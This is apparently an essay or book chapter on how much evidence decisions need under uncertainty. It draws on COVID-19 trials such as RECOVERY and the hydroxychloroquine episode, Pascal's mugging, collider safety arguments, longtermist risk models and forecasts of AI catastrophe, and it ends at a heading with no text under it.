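Apart from blinding, the registered designs of the COVID-19 trials were about as good as those of trials for similar illnesses, and generally better than those of trials as a whole. But registrations only describe plans, and Hutchinson and colleagues found that 23% of the early trials could not recruit properly. The main problem, though, seems to be that researchers kept their usual habits in an emergency. A trial of 100 patients wastes little in a normal year, but in the spring of 2020 it used up patients and staff when a correct answer could have saved thousands of lives.

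### The hydroxychloroquine story

Hydroxychloroquine, a cheap, old malaria drug, had shown some effect against the coronavirus in laboratory cells. On 20 March 2020, Didier Raoult's team in Marseille published a study of 36 patients. After six days, 14 of the 20 who took the drug had no detectable virus, compared with 2 of the 16 who did not. The team had not randomised the patients, and some of the controls were in other hospitals. It had also left six treated patients out of the results, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. No patient in the control group died or needed intensive care. The journal accepted the paper a day after receiving it and did not retract it until December 2024.

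President Donald Trump promoted the drug the day after the study appeared. On 28 March the FDA authorised it for emergency use, according to *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*. The authorisation covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial, but prescriptions rose sharply. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* reports that 59% of 1,376 patients at a New York hospital that spring received the drug.

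The next mistake was in the opposite direction. On 22 May *The Lancet* published a paper claiming that patients who took hydroxychloroquine were more likely to die. Its data supposedly covered 96,000 patients in 671 hospitals and came from Surgisphere, a small American company. Within days the World Health Organization paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its own trial, and British regulators stopped recruitment to other trials of the drug. Outside researchers then noticed impossible details, such as more deaths in Australia than the country had recorded. Surgisphere would not give independent auditors the full data, and three of the paper's four authors retracted it on 4 June. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another paper based on Surgisphere data the same day.

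Haste explains only part of the scandal, which Macquarie University's *Coronavirus* treats as a warning about "fast science". Journal reviewers rarely see the raw data, so a slower review might well have missed the problem too. The authorities' haste did the most damage, because they halted trials within days over one paper that nobody outside had checked. Fast criticism was useful because it got the paper retracted in 13 days.

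The reliable answer came on 5 June, when the British RECOVERY trial reported that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. The FDA withdrew its authorisation ten days later, 11 weeks after granting it. *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19* later pooled 26 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine with about 10,000 patients and found that the drug slightly increased the risk of death. Nearly half of those patients came from RECOVERY.

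Some questions never got a good answer. PRINCIPLE, another British trial, gave hydroxychloroquine to people who were ill at home, but regulators closed that arm early because of events outside the trial. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine*, published only in 2025, found no evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital, but the trial had recruited too few patients to rule out a benefit.

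### A trial that was both fast and rigorous

Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University, who led RECOVERY, were in as much of a hurry as the Marseille team. They enrolled their first patient on 19 March, about nine days after drafting the protocol and one day before the Marseille study appeared. By mid-June they had enrolled more than 11,000 patients in over 170 hospitals.

They managed this by making the trial very simple. A doctor entered a few details about a patient on a website, and a computer randomly assigned the patient to usual care or to one of several treatments. Staff filled in one short form at the end. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, which the researchers could usually find in the health service's records. It was a platform trial, meaning that several drugs shared a single control group and the researchers could drop or add a drug without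 starting a new trial.

One weakness in RECOVERY's design was that patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. That can distort judgments about who feels better, but it has much less effect on a count of deaths.

Of the 1,561 patients assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 27.0% died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who got usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was large enough to rule out a reduction in deaths of more than about 3%, judging by the figures in *Current COVID-19 treatments*.

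On 16 June, 89 days after the first patient joined the trial, the team announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Of the 2,104 patients assigned to it, 22.9% died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 on usual care. The effect depended on how ill the patients were.

| Patients at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
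| On oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators, and may have harmed those who needed no oxygen. No doctor could have worked this out from experience with a few dozen patients. Experts had disagreed about steroids, and the World Health Organization was advising against their routine use.

Much of the speed came from preparation. Britain already had research nurses in most of its hospitals and a national health service with linked records. After the flu pandemic of 2009, British funders had also paid researchers to design several trials, get them approved and keep them on hold until the next pandemic. One of these would have tested a low dose of steroids in hospital patients with flu. In the spring of 2020, the country's chief medical officers asked hospitals to enrol patients in the national trials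 and discouraged doctors from prescribing unproven drugs outside them.

The United States had more money but less of this preparation. Stern and Trusheim (2024), in *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise*, a report for the US health department, found that fragmented medical records had forced the country to rely on evidence from Britain, Israel and elsewhere. The American partnership ACTIV launched 11 large trial protocols, and *The statistical design and analysis of pandemic platform trials* recommends only three next time, each larger. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2022) called for permanent trial networks that can be "warmed up" in an emergency. But *Adapting research ethics for global health crises* (2026) reviewed official guidelines on pandemic research and found that preparedness was one of their less common themes.

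### Whether a crisis justifies lower standards

The ethicists Alex London and Jonathan Kimmelman argued in *Science* in 2020 against "pandemic research exceptionalism", the idea that an emergency excuses weaker research. *Back to WHAT?* quotes their five conditions for a trial. The trial should address an important gap, have a rigorous design, follow a preplanned analysis, report its results fully and promptly, and be able to finish while the answer is still useful. Their main example was hydroxychloroquine. Researchers were then planning more than 18 North American trials of the drug with over 75,000 patients in total, about 16 times as many as RECOVERY needed.

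Raoult took the opposite view and, as Stegenga recalled in *Fast Science and Philosophy of Science* (2020), complained of a "dictatorship of the methodologists". A more reasonable objection to London and Kimmelman is that flawed evidence is better than none while people are dying, but this assumes that good evidence takes much longer to get. *Obstacles and Considerations Related to Clinical Trial Research During the COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that thousands of new patients were seeking care every day, so a well-organised trial could enrol enough patients quickly. RECOVERY, for example, got its answers in about three months.

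In a 2024 paper called *Fast Science*, the philosopher of science Jacob Stegenga takes a middle position. He accepts that scientists may break some of their usual rules if a threat is grave, close and plausible enough. But he thinks their work should stay as close as possible to ordinary good practice, and that the research behind a response should not rest on the same doubtful assumptions as the research that measures the threat. For example, an epidemic model that overestimates how often people infect strangers will exaggerate both the danger and the benefit of closing restaurants.

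A separate dispute was about whether governments should act before they had good evidence. On 17 March 2020, the Stanford epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned in the health publication STAT that countries were making enormous decisions without reliable data. He estimated from deaths on a cruise ship that the virus killed between 0.05% and 1% of the people it infected. If it infected 1% of Americans and killed 0.3% of those, about 10,000 would die. He feared that long lockdowns might do more harm than that. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch replied the next day that people already knew enough to act. He agreed that better data were essential, but pointed to hospitals in Wuhan and northern Italy, which had shown what happened when the virus spread unchecked.

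Events supported Lipsitch. American deaths passed 100 on the day Ioannidis's article appeared and 10,000 on 6 April, doubling about every three days. Many of those who died had probably caught the virus before he wrote the article. His range for the death rate was reasonable, and later estimates for rich countries fell near the top of it. His serious error was to use 1% as an example of how many people might be infected, when nothing was yet in place to keep the virus from spreading further.

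Ioannidis had a stronger case when he demanded that governments find out whether their measures worked. Governments tested few of them. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* (Barosa, Jamrozik and Prasad, 2023) treats research as a duty in an emergency and extends that duty to measures other than drugs.

Masks are a good example because people managed to test them. In April 2020, Trisha Greenhalgh of Oxford University and four colleagues argued in the *BMJ* that governments should recommend masks without waiting for trials, because masks were cheap and might prevent some infections, and the danger was grave. Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall answered that caution could also count against masks, which might have harmful effects that nobody had studied, such as leading people who felt protected to stop keeping their distance. Stegenga reports a similar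 argument about lockdowns by the philosopher Julian Reiss, who said that the precautionary principle does not settle whether to be more careful about the virus or about the measures against it.

A Danish trial assigned about 6,000 people to either a group advised to wear masks or a control group. In the mask group, 1.8% caught the coronavirus, compared with 2.1% of the controls, a result compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. The trial measured only whether masks protected the wearer. A much larger trial in 600 villages in Bangladesh tested a campaign that raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%.

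Greenhalgh's recommendation therefore looks sensible, since even a small benefit can justify a cheap measure. But these results fall well short of showing that masks could control the epidemic. The Danish team could run its trial because the authorities were not yet recommending masks. Once everyone in a country has to wear them, researchers can't form a control group. A government that wants to act immediately can still learn something by introducing a measure in some randomly chosen places a few weeks before others.

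### Risks that nobody can test by trial

In 2020, haste did the most damage when researchers left out control groups or split patients among rival trials, or when policymakers acted on unchecked results. Starting quickly, getting approval in days and publishing at once did little harm when the study was sound. Vaccine makers also saved months by building production lines before they knew whether their vaccines worked. They risked money by doing this, but they still tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people.

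Scientific American's *The Dangers of Fast Science* responds to calls for faster science on climate change and AI by arguing that research needs to slow down. The RECOVERY trial is good evidence against slowing down as a general rule, but its speed depended on having plenty of patients and an outcome known within 28 days. A trial of asbestos, however well organised, would have needed about 40 years to detect most cases of mesothelioma. A danger that has not yet appeared may have no cases to study.

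Researchers studying such risks can still cut corners, and the philosopher Dellsén gives two examples in *Hurried Science and the Tracking Problem*. In 1978, New York State's health department investigated homes at Love Canal, a neighbourhood built around an old chemical dump. Within a few months it told residents that the area beyond the evacuated homes was safe, because 16% of pregnancies there had ended in miscarriage, close to a normal rate of 14.7%. Beverly Paigen, a cancer researcher at the department who was not part of the investigation, found that the "normal" rate came from poor women who had previously had twins or a child with birth defects. Before moving to Love Canal, the women there had a rate of 8.5%. The department had also assumed the danger would fall steadily with distance from the dump, but Paigen found more miscarriages along old stream beds, where chemicals could travel.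 Other scientists disputed her survey, which was small and unfunded, but her objection to the comparison did not depend on it.

The second example is Mount St Helens, which erupted sideways in May 1980 and killed 57 people, many of them outside the official danger zone. Government geologists had been working under pressure for two months. They relied heavily on an earlier study that had not considered a sideways eruption after a landslide. When the north side began to swell, they discussed the possibility of a landslide but did not work out how large it might be or how it would affect the eruption.

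Dellsén argues that a shortcut is much more dangerous when it is "untracked", meaning that the experts don't notice it or don't understand how it weakens the result. A sample of only ten patients is obvious to everyone, but it is much harder to see that nobody has questioned an assumption or thought of another explanation. He concludes that scientists who have to hurry should at least say what they skipped. The geologists, for instance, could have told loggers and residents that they had studied only some of the ways the volcano might erupt.

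That is good advice, but the hydroxychloroquine story suggests that it is not enough. It does little good for specialists to know that a result is weak if the people who act on it don't. Dellsén considers the small early trials fairly harmless because scientists were "under no illusion" about them. Yet the FDA authorised the drug, and doctors gave it to a great many patients.

For speculative risks, this makes early criticism from outsiders especially valuable. Bringing in someone like Paigen before an announcement might take a week or two, which is a small part of the warning time for most dangers. Stegenga's second condition also matters more here, because the people who first describe a speculative risk often propose the remedy too, and they may use one model for both. Researchers can also test parts of a danger when they can't test the whole. Nobody can run a controlled trial of losing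 control of AI, but a laboratory can train many copies of a small model, apply a safety method to a random half, and have a separate team check whether it worked. A good result wouldn't show whether the method works on a much more capable system.

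## How much weight a poorly evidenced risk deserves

The evidence for many speculative risks will stay poor for years, but people still have to decide how much weight to give *p*, the probability that a risk is real. The timing test favours early action at almost any probability if the harm *D* is large enough, because the threshold C/(C + (e − l)D) shrinks towards zero as *D* grows.

Suppose that starting a $10 billion programme early would raise the chance of preventing human extinction by ten percentage points if the threat is real. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. The programme is then worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is above about one in 800,000. Some writers also count everyone who would never be born, using estimates as high as 10⁵² people. With that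 estimate, the threshold has more than 40 zeros after the decimal point, and it is hard to be sure that even a ridiculous danger is less likely than that.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents this difficulty as a short dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at one in 1,000, but he refuses an offer of 2,000 times the money because he thinks so large a payment is much less likely. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days in exchange for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

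Pascal should have kept to his first answer to the mugger instead of naming a probability before he heard the promise. If a promise becomes less believable at least as fast as it grows, no offer is good enough. But probabilities may not always fall that fast. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a version without magic, in which a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny chance that an everyday act will change humanity's long-term future.

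Tiny chances on opposite sides may also cancel out. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) considered whether a remote chance of disaster would forbid even dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody knows of a plausible way for this to destroy the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as dangerous. In the timing test, *e* and *l* would then be equal, and no harm, however large, would justify acting. This argument answers most muggers, but it doesn't apply to a risk that has a plausible mechanism and a remedy more likely to help than to hurt.

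Where the chances don't cancel out, every remaining answer has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works 99.9% of the time, then for one worth 100 years that works 99.8% of the time, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of living even another day is less than one in 10²¹.

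One option is to ignore very small probabilities, but the philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, reports proposed cut-offs ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in two quadrillion. Cycling 35 miles carries roughly a one-in-a-million risk of death, so the higher cut-off would leave no reason to wear a helmet on such a ride, even though about one cyclist would die in a million of these rides. The rule's results also depend on how finely people describe the possible outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years consists of countless slightly different lives, each with a tiny probability, and a rule that ignored them all would treat the whole chance as worthless. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, but they find that their version still rejects some very good trades.

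Another way is to limit how good or bad any outcome can be. The mugger's extra days would then eventually add almost nothing. But if wonderful civilisations had flourished long ago in distant galaxies, the universe might already be near the limit on goodness, and rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would hardly count. A limit on badness seems even less plausible, since another year of misery does not hurt less because others have already suffered.

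Both methods have trouble with a simple lottery that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose someone changes it so that 99% of the winning tickets save ten times as many people and the other 1% save one person fewer. That is surely an improvement, and so is each further change of the same kind to the same tickets. After 1,000 changes, the lottery has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks that a slightly lower probability can outweigh any increase in the number saved has to reject one of these improvements.

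People can instead accept the result and keep multiplying probabilities by payoffs. They must then give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a prize whenever the prize is large enough. Any chance of an infinite reward would also outweigh every finite reward, which leads back to Pascal's original argument for believing in God. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

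Most arguments for early action don't depend on solving this paradox. The committee members in 1976 thought a swine flu pandemic had a 2% to 20% chance, and the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. The philosopher Price (2023) points out in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are also "very far from tiny". A programme that is worthwhile at a probability of 1%, counting only people alive today, doesn't rely on the mugger's reasoning at all, but a programme is much closer to his offer if it needs 10⁵² future lives to make up for a probability nobody can defend.

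### When a reassuring estimate is too low

A very low estimate can be just as untrustworthy as the mugger's promise. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, Ord and colleagues point out, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

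where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it is. The true probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Particle colliders are the main example. Before the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole able to swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a study of its safety, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flaw would mean a 0.1% chance of disaster. Then

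P(X) = 10⁻⁴⁰ × 0.9999 + 0.001 × 0.0001,

which is about one in 10 million, or 650 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. The physicists' own figure contributes practically nothing to this result. It could have been 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ and the answer would be the same.

The chance of a mistake in a safety argument may be higher than one in 10,000. A safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, put one danger below two in a billion per year, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.3%. The collider's safety case did have a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have been alive to observe the opposite. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed. Their corrected estimate still put the risk below one in a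 trillion per year, so this flaw had not hidden a danger. A mistake did hide one in 1954, when the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

The weakest number in the collider example is the 0.1% chance of disaster if the safety study is flawed. Ord and colleagues thought it would be "overly bold" to go below 0.15% without a substantial argument. But most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the experiment any more dangerous, and Castle Bravo differs from the collider because it was meant to produce an explosion. If a flaw in the collider study meant only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the expected deaths would fall from 650 to less than one. The collider's safe operation can't show which figure was right, because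 a safe run was nearly certain under either.

Independent arguments are a better way to reduce the uncertainty. Mangano's study argued that black holes of this kind would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each had a one-in-100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. That chance would be much higher if the arguments shared an assumption.

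The formula lowers frightening estimates as well as raising reassuring ones. Suppose an argument implies a 99% chance that advanced AI will kill everyone. If the argument has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the probability is 5% in that case, the overall probability is about 71%. Someone who gave the argument only a 50% chance of being right would get 52%.

### Who has to supply the evidence

Thorstad thinks many arguments about humanity's long-term future fail even without this correction, because their central claims are implausible to begin with and nobody has offered enough evidence to overcome that. He objects especially to the reply that the probability is surely not trivial. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell had written that "even just a 1% chance of extremely high stakes" is enough to make the expected stakes high. Thorstad answers that the 1% needs support, because people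 can invent any number of stories with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for a very long time. Most of these stories exclude one another, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, and nearly all of those probabilities must be tiny.

He adds that people can't keep making the same reply. If an argument has six doubtful assumptions and each has a 1% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is one in a trillion.

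Yetter-Chappell replied that he had been explaining how expected value works, not trying to persuade someone who thinks the probability negligible. Thorstad's earlier work had called the evidence for one such claim "inconclusive", and Yetter-Chappell is right that this is compatible with a probability of 1% or much more. But someone who wants to act on the 1% still has to defend it, and more specific claims should need a stronger defense. "AI may kill a great many people this century" covers many possible routes to disaster, while a forecast of how safe humanity will be for the next million years is correct only if a long series of things goes right.

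Thorstad's other argument concerns the size of *D*. It is natural to think that a higher risk of extinction makes reducing it more valuable, but *High risk, low reward* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its simplest model, every century of human life has the same value *v* and carries the same risk of extinction *r*. Surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*, counting everything that may follow. An action that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is

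fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting the risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if it is 2%. A one-point cut is worth less at high risk because, if the risk stays high, people who escape one catastrophe will probably meet another before long.

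Half a century of human life is still an immense benefit, enough to justify many precautions. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty. His model also makes the timing test easier to use. At a continuing risk of 20%, the loss from extinction is about five centuries of human life instead of 10⁵² lives, so the threshold does not fall to nearly zero.

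### Whether this century is unusually dangerous

The usual reply is that the risk will not stay high, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. On this view, humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, but will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

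| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Reducing a risk now has very high value only if the danger passes soon and leaves very little risk behind. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

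Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a drop in risk of several orders of magnitude. Leopold Aschenbrenner made an economic argument that as people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible society would spend a growing share of its income on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he doubts that it applies to dangers that come from new technology rather than consumption. He also notes that each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety. Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. For people who expect such AI within decades, that is probably the most important reason to believe the hypothesis.

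The risk could also fall gradually. Suppose it is 20% divided by the number of the century, which makes it 20% this century, 10% in the next and 6.7% in the third. Humanity then has about a 14% chance of lasting a million years. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the chance of lasting even 5,000 years would be about one in 70,000. A gradual decline is a reasonable guess, because each century that people survive is evidence that the danger is lower than they feared.

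Uncertainty about the risk also makes the future more valuable than a single best guess implies. *Extinction risk and longtermism* compares the economist Nicholas Stern's figure of 0.1% a year with Yew-Kwang Ng's view that this was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at a constant risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. Someone who finds the two risk estimates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as under a constant risk of about 0.018%.

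Responding to Mathers (2025), *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, the economist Philip Trammell argued instead that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much long-term good as a donation to the best conventional charity does in the short term, even with a modest estimate of the future's value. Thorstad accepts that money for an early asteroid survey was well spent but thinks such cases are special. He seems to be right about speculative risks, because astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits, but nobody can do anything similar for a technology that does not exist yet.

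### How the cost of a mistake affects the evidence needed

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who claim that a danger exists, but under an older argument, those who claim that something is safe bear part of it. The philosopher Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision should depend on how serious a mistake would be. People need much better evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the risk of such mistakes "inductive risk".

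Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis, because they can report its probability and let others decide what to do with it. The timing test works this way. Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept that the evidence supports it. Heather Douglas later pointed to judgements that scientists make even earlier. In her main example, experts who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours raises more false alarms but misses fewer poisons.

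Price draws on Douglas's comparison of hospitals with courts. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had heart attacks, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price sums up the lesson as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the larger the possible disaster, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously. He criticised a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", arguing that the journal needed far more certainty to dismiss the danger than others needed to raise it.

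This is persuasive as a reason to study a risk, where a mistake wastes little. It is weaker as a reason for restrictions, because Douglas's principle also applies to the consequences of a false alarm. The swine flu committee set a very low bar for vaccinating the whole country after assuming that an unnecessary vaccination would do no harm.

People can also count the harm from a mistake twice. Suppose a scientist thinks a danger has a 2% chance of occurring but reports 10% to be on the safe side. A minister who then multiplies the 10% by the damage will overstate the expected loss fivefold. Scientists can avoid this by reporting 2% and separately listing the doubtful judgements behind it.

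### Three versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle turns concern about mistakes into a rule, but its versions give different advice. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule would be absurdly cautious on its own, so he limited it to cases that meet three conditions taken from John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures, and the other options must have possible outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner also required that the outcomes be realistic, which excludes the threat made by Pascal's mugger.

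Whether his rule applies to advanced AI depends mostly on the condition about gains. Someone content with their present life may meet it, but a person dying of a disease that AI might cure does not, and neither does anyone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery.

In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein argued against the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation of every possible danger, however speculative the evidence. He did not object to modest versions, which only rule out uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing. He argued that the strong version forbids every option, because precautions are dangerous too. In the American dispute over nitrites in bacon, for example, both allowing and banning them were dangerous. Sunstein thought the strong version seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others.

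Daniel Steel's 2015 version tries to meet this objection by requiring a precaution to be proportional to the danger. The precaution must be consistent, meaning that the reasoning that supports it must not also count against it. Among consistent precautions, people should choose the one that costs least. The government's compromise on nitrites is consistent, but a complete ban is not, because anyone worried enough about cancer to support a ban should also worry about botulism.

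Steel's version is the most useful of the three for ordinary hazards, but it needs the same standard of evidence for both sides. Opponents of a pause in AI development can describe a catastrophe in which a less careful country takes the lead. If a plausible mechanism is enough to count extinction by AI as a danger, it is also enough to count this catastrophe as one. Both pausing and refusing to pause may then fail the test, and the choice again depends on how likely each danger is.

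### What forecasters have said

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. About half were experts on those threats, and the rest were superforecasters. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were about 2% and 0.4%. The two groups argued for months, with rewards for persuading each other, but their estimates hardly changed.

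The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
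| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These results are weak evidence for trusting the experts' higher estimates of risk. All four come largely from a single trend that both groups underestimated. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts may simply expect more progress in their own fields, which made their forecasts more accurate in AI but less accurate elsewhere. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

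The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk, and the best short-term forecasters disagreed about whether humanity is in danger.

Since then, superforecasters have moved closer to the experts on how much AI will matter, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a report on a survey from April and May 2026. Even so, AI nearly reached one of their end-of-year forecasts before the survey closed. Both groups expected AI to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026. AI could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that reliability when the survey opened, and on 8 May METR reported a model that had reached three hours and six minutes.

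Forecasters associate faster AI progress with more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe again meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If one person held both estimates and considered only these two scenarios, raising their chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60% would raise their overall estimate from 3.6% to 6.8%. Someone can therefore badly underestimate AI progress and still be wrong about the total risk by less than a factor of two.

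### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction by AI are too unreliable for policy. A probability can come from a record of similar events, a well-tested theory, or personal judgement. For this risk, they wrote, only judgement is available, and nobody can check it. People would need something like a hundred comparable cases to tell whether a forecaster who says 3% is more accurate than one who says 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments owe people reasons they can examine before restricting what citizens do.

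The tournament's results support much of this. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed about eightfold, and accuracy on short-term forecasts did not show which estimate was better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out further problems with surveys of AI researchers: people who choose to work in a field may be unusually optimistic about it, different wordings of a question produce substantially different answers, and no expert has a record of predicting human-level AI.

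Price answers that people can't avoid rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the choices. A government that rejects every estimate and carries on as before is behaving as if the risk were small. This is a good reply, but it doesn't make the estimates any better.

How much the unreliability of these estimates matters depends on the decision. The $10 billion programme would be worthwhile even at the superforecasters' 0.4% chance of extinction if it raised the chance of preventing extinction by one part in 30,000. The dispute between 0.4% and 3% therefore doesn't affect whether it should start, and critics would do better to ask whether the programme would work at all. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion without using the numbers. They recommend measures that would help even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

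The case for a long delay in building advanced AI depends much more on the estimate. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of the roughly 62 million deaths that occur each year. About 0.8% of the people now alive would then die because of a one-year delay, so to benefit this group overall, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by at least 0.8 percentage points. No delay could reduce it that much if the risk is only 0.4%, as the superforecasters estimated. At the experts' estimate of 3%, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it removed more than about a quarter of the risk.

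## Acting in stages as evidence comes in

People who disagree about whether a risk is 0.4% or 3% can still take some steps now and agree on what they will do later if particular evidence turns up.

Acting in stages can lower the expected cost in the timing test's example, which has a 20% risk, a harm of 100 and a response costing 10. The expected cost was 10 for acting at once and 16 for waiting. Suppose people instead spend 2 on preparation that raises the chance that late action works from 0.3 to 0.9, and respond fully only if the risk proves real. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.2 × (10 + 0.1 × 100), which is 6.

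### Ways to stage a response

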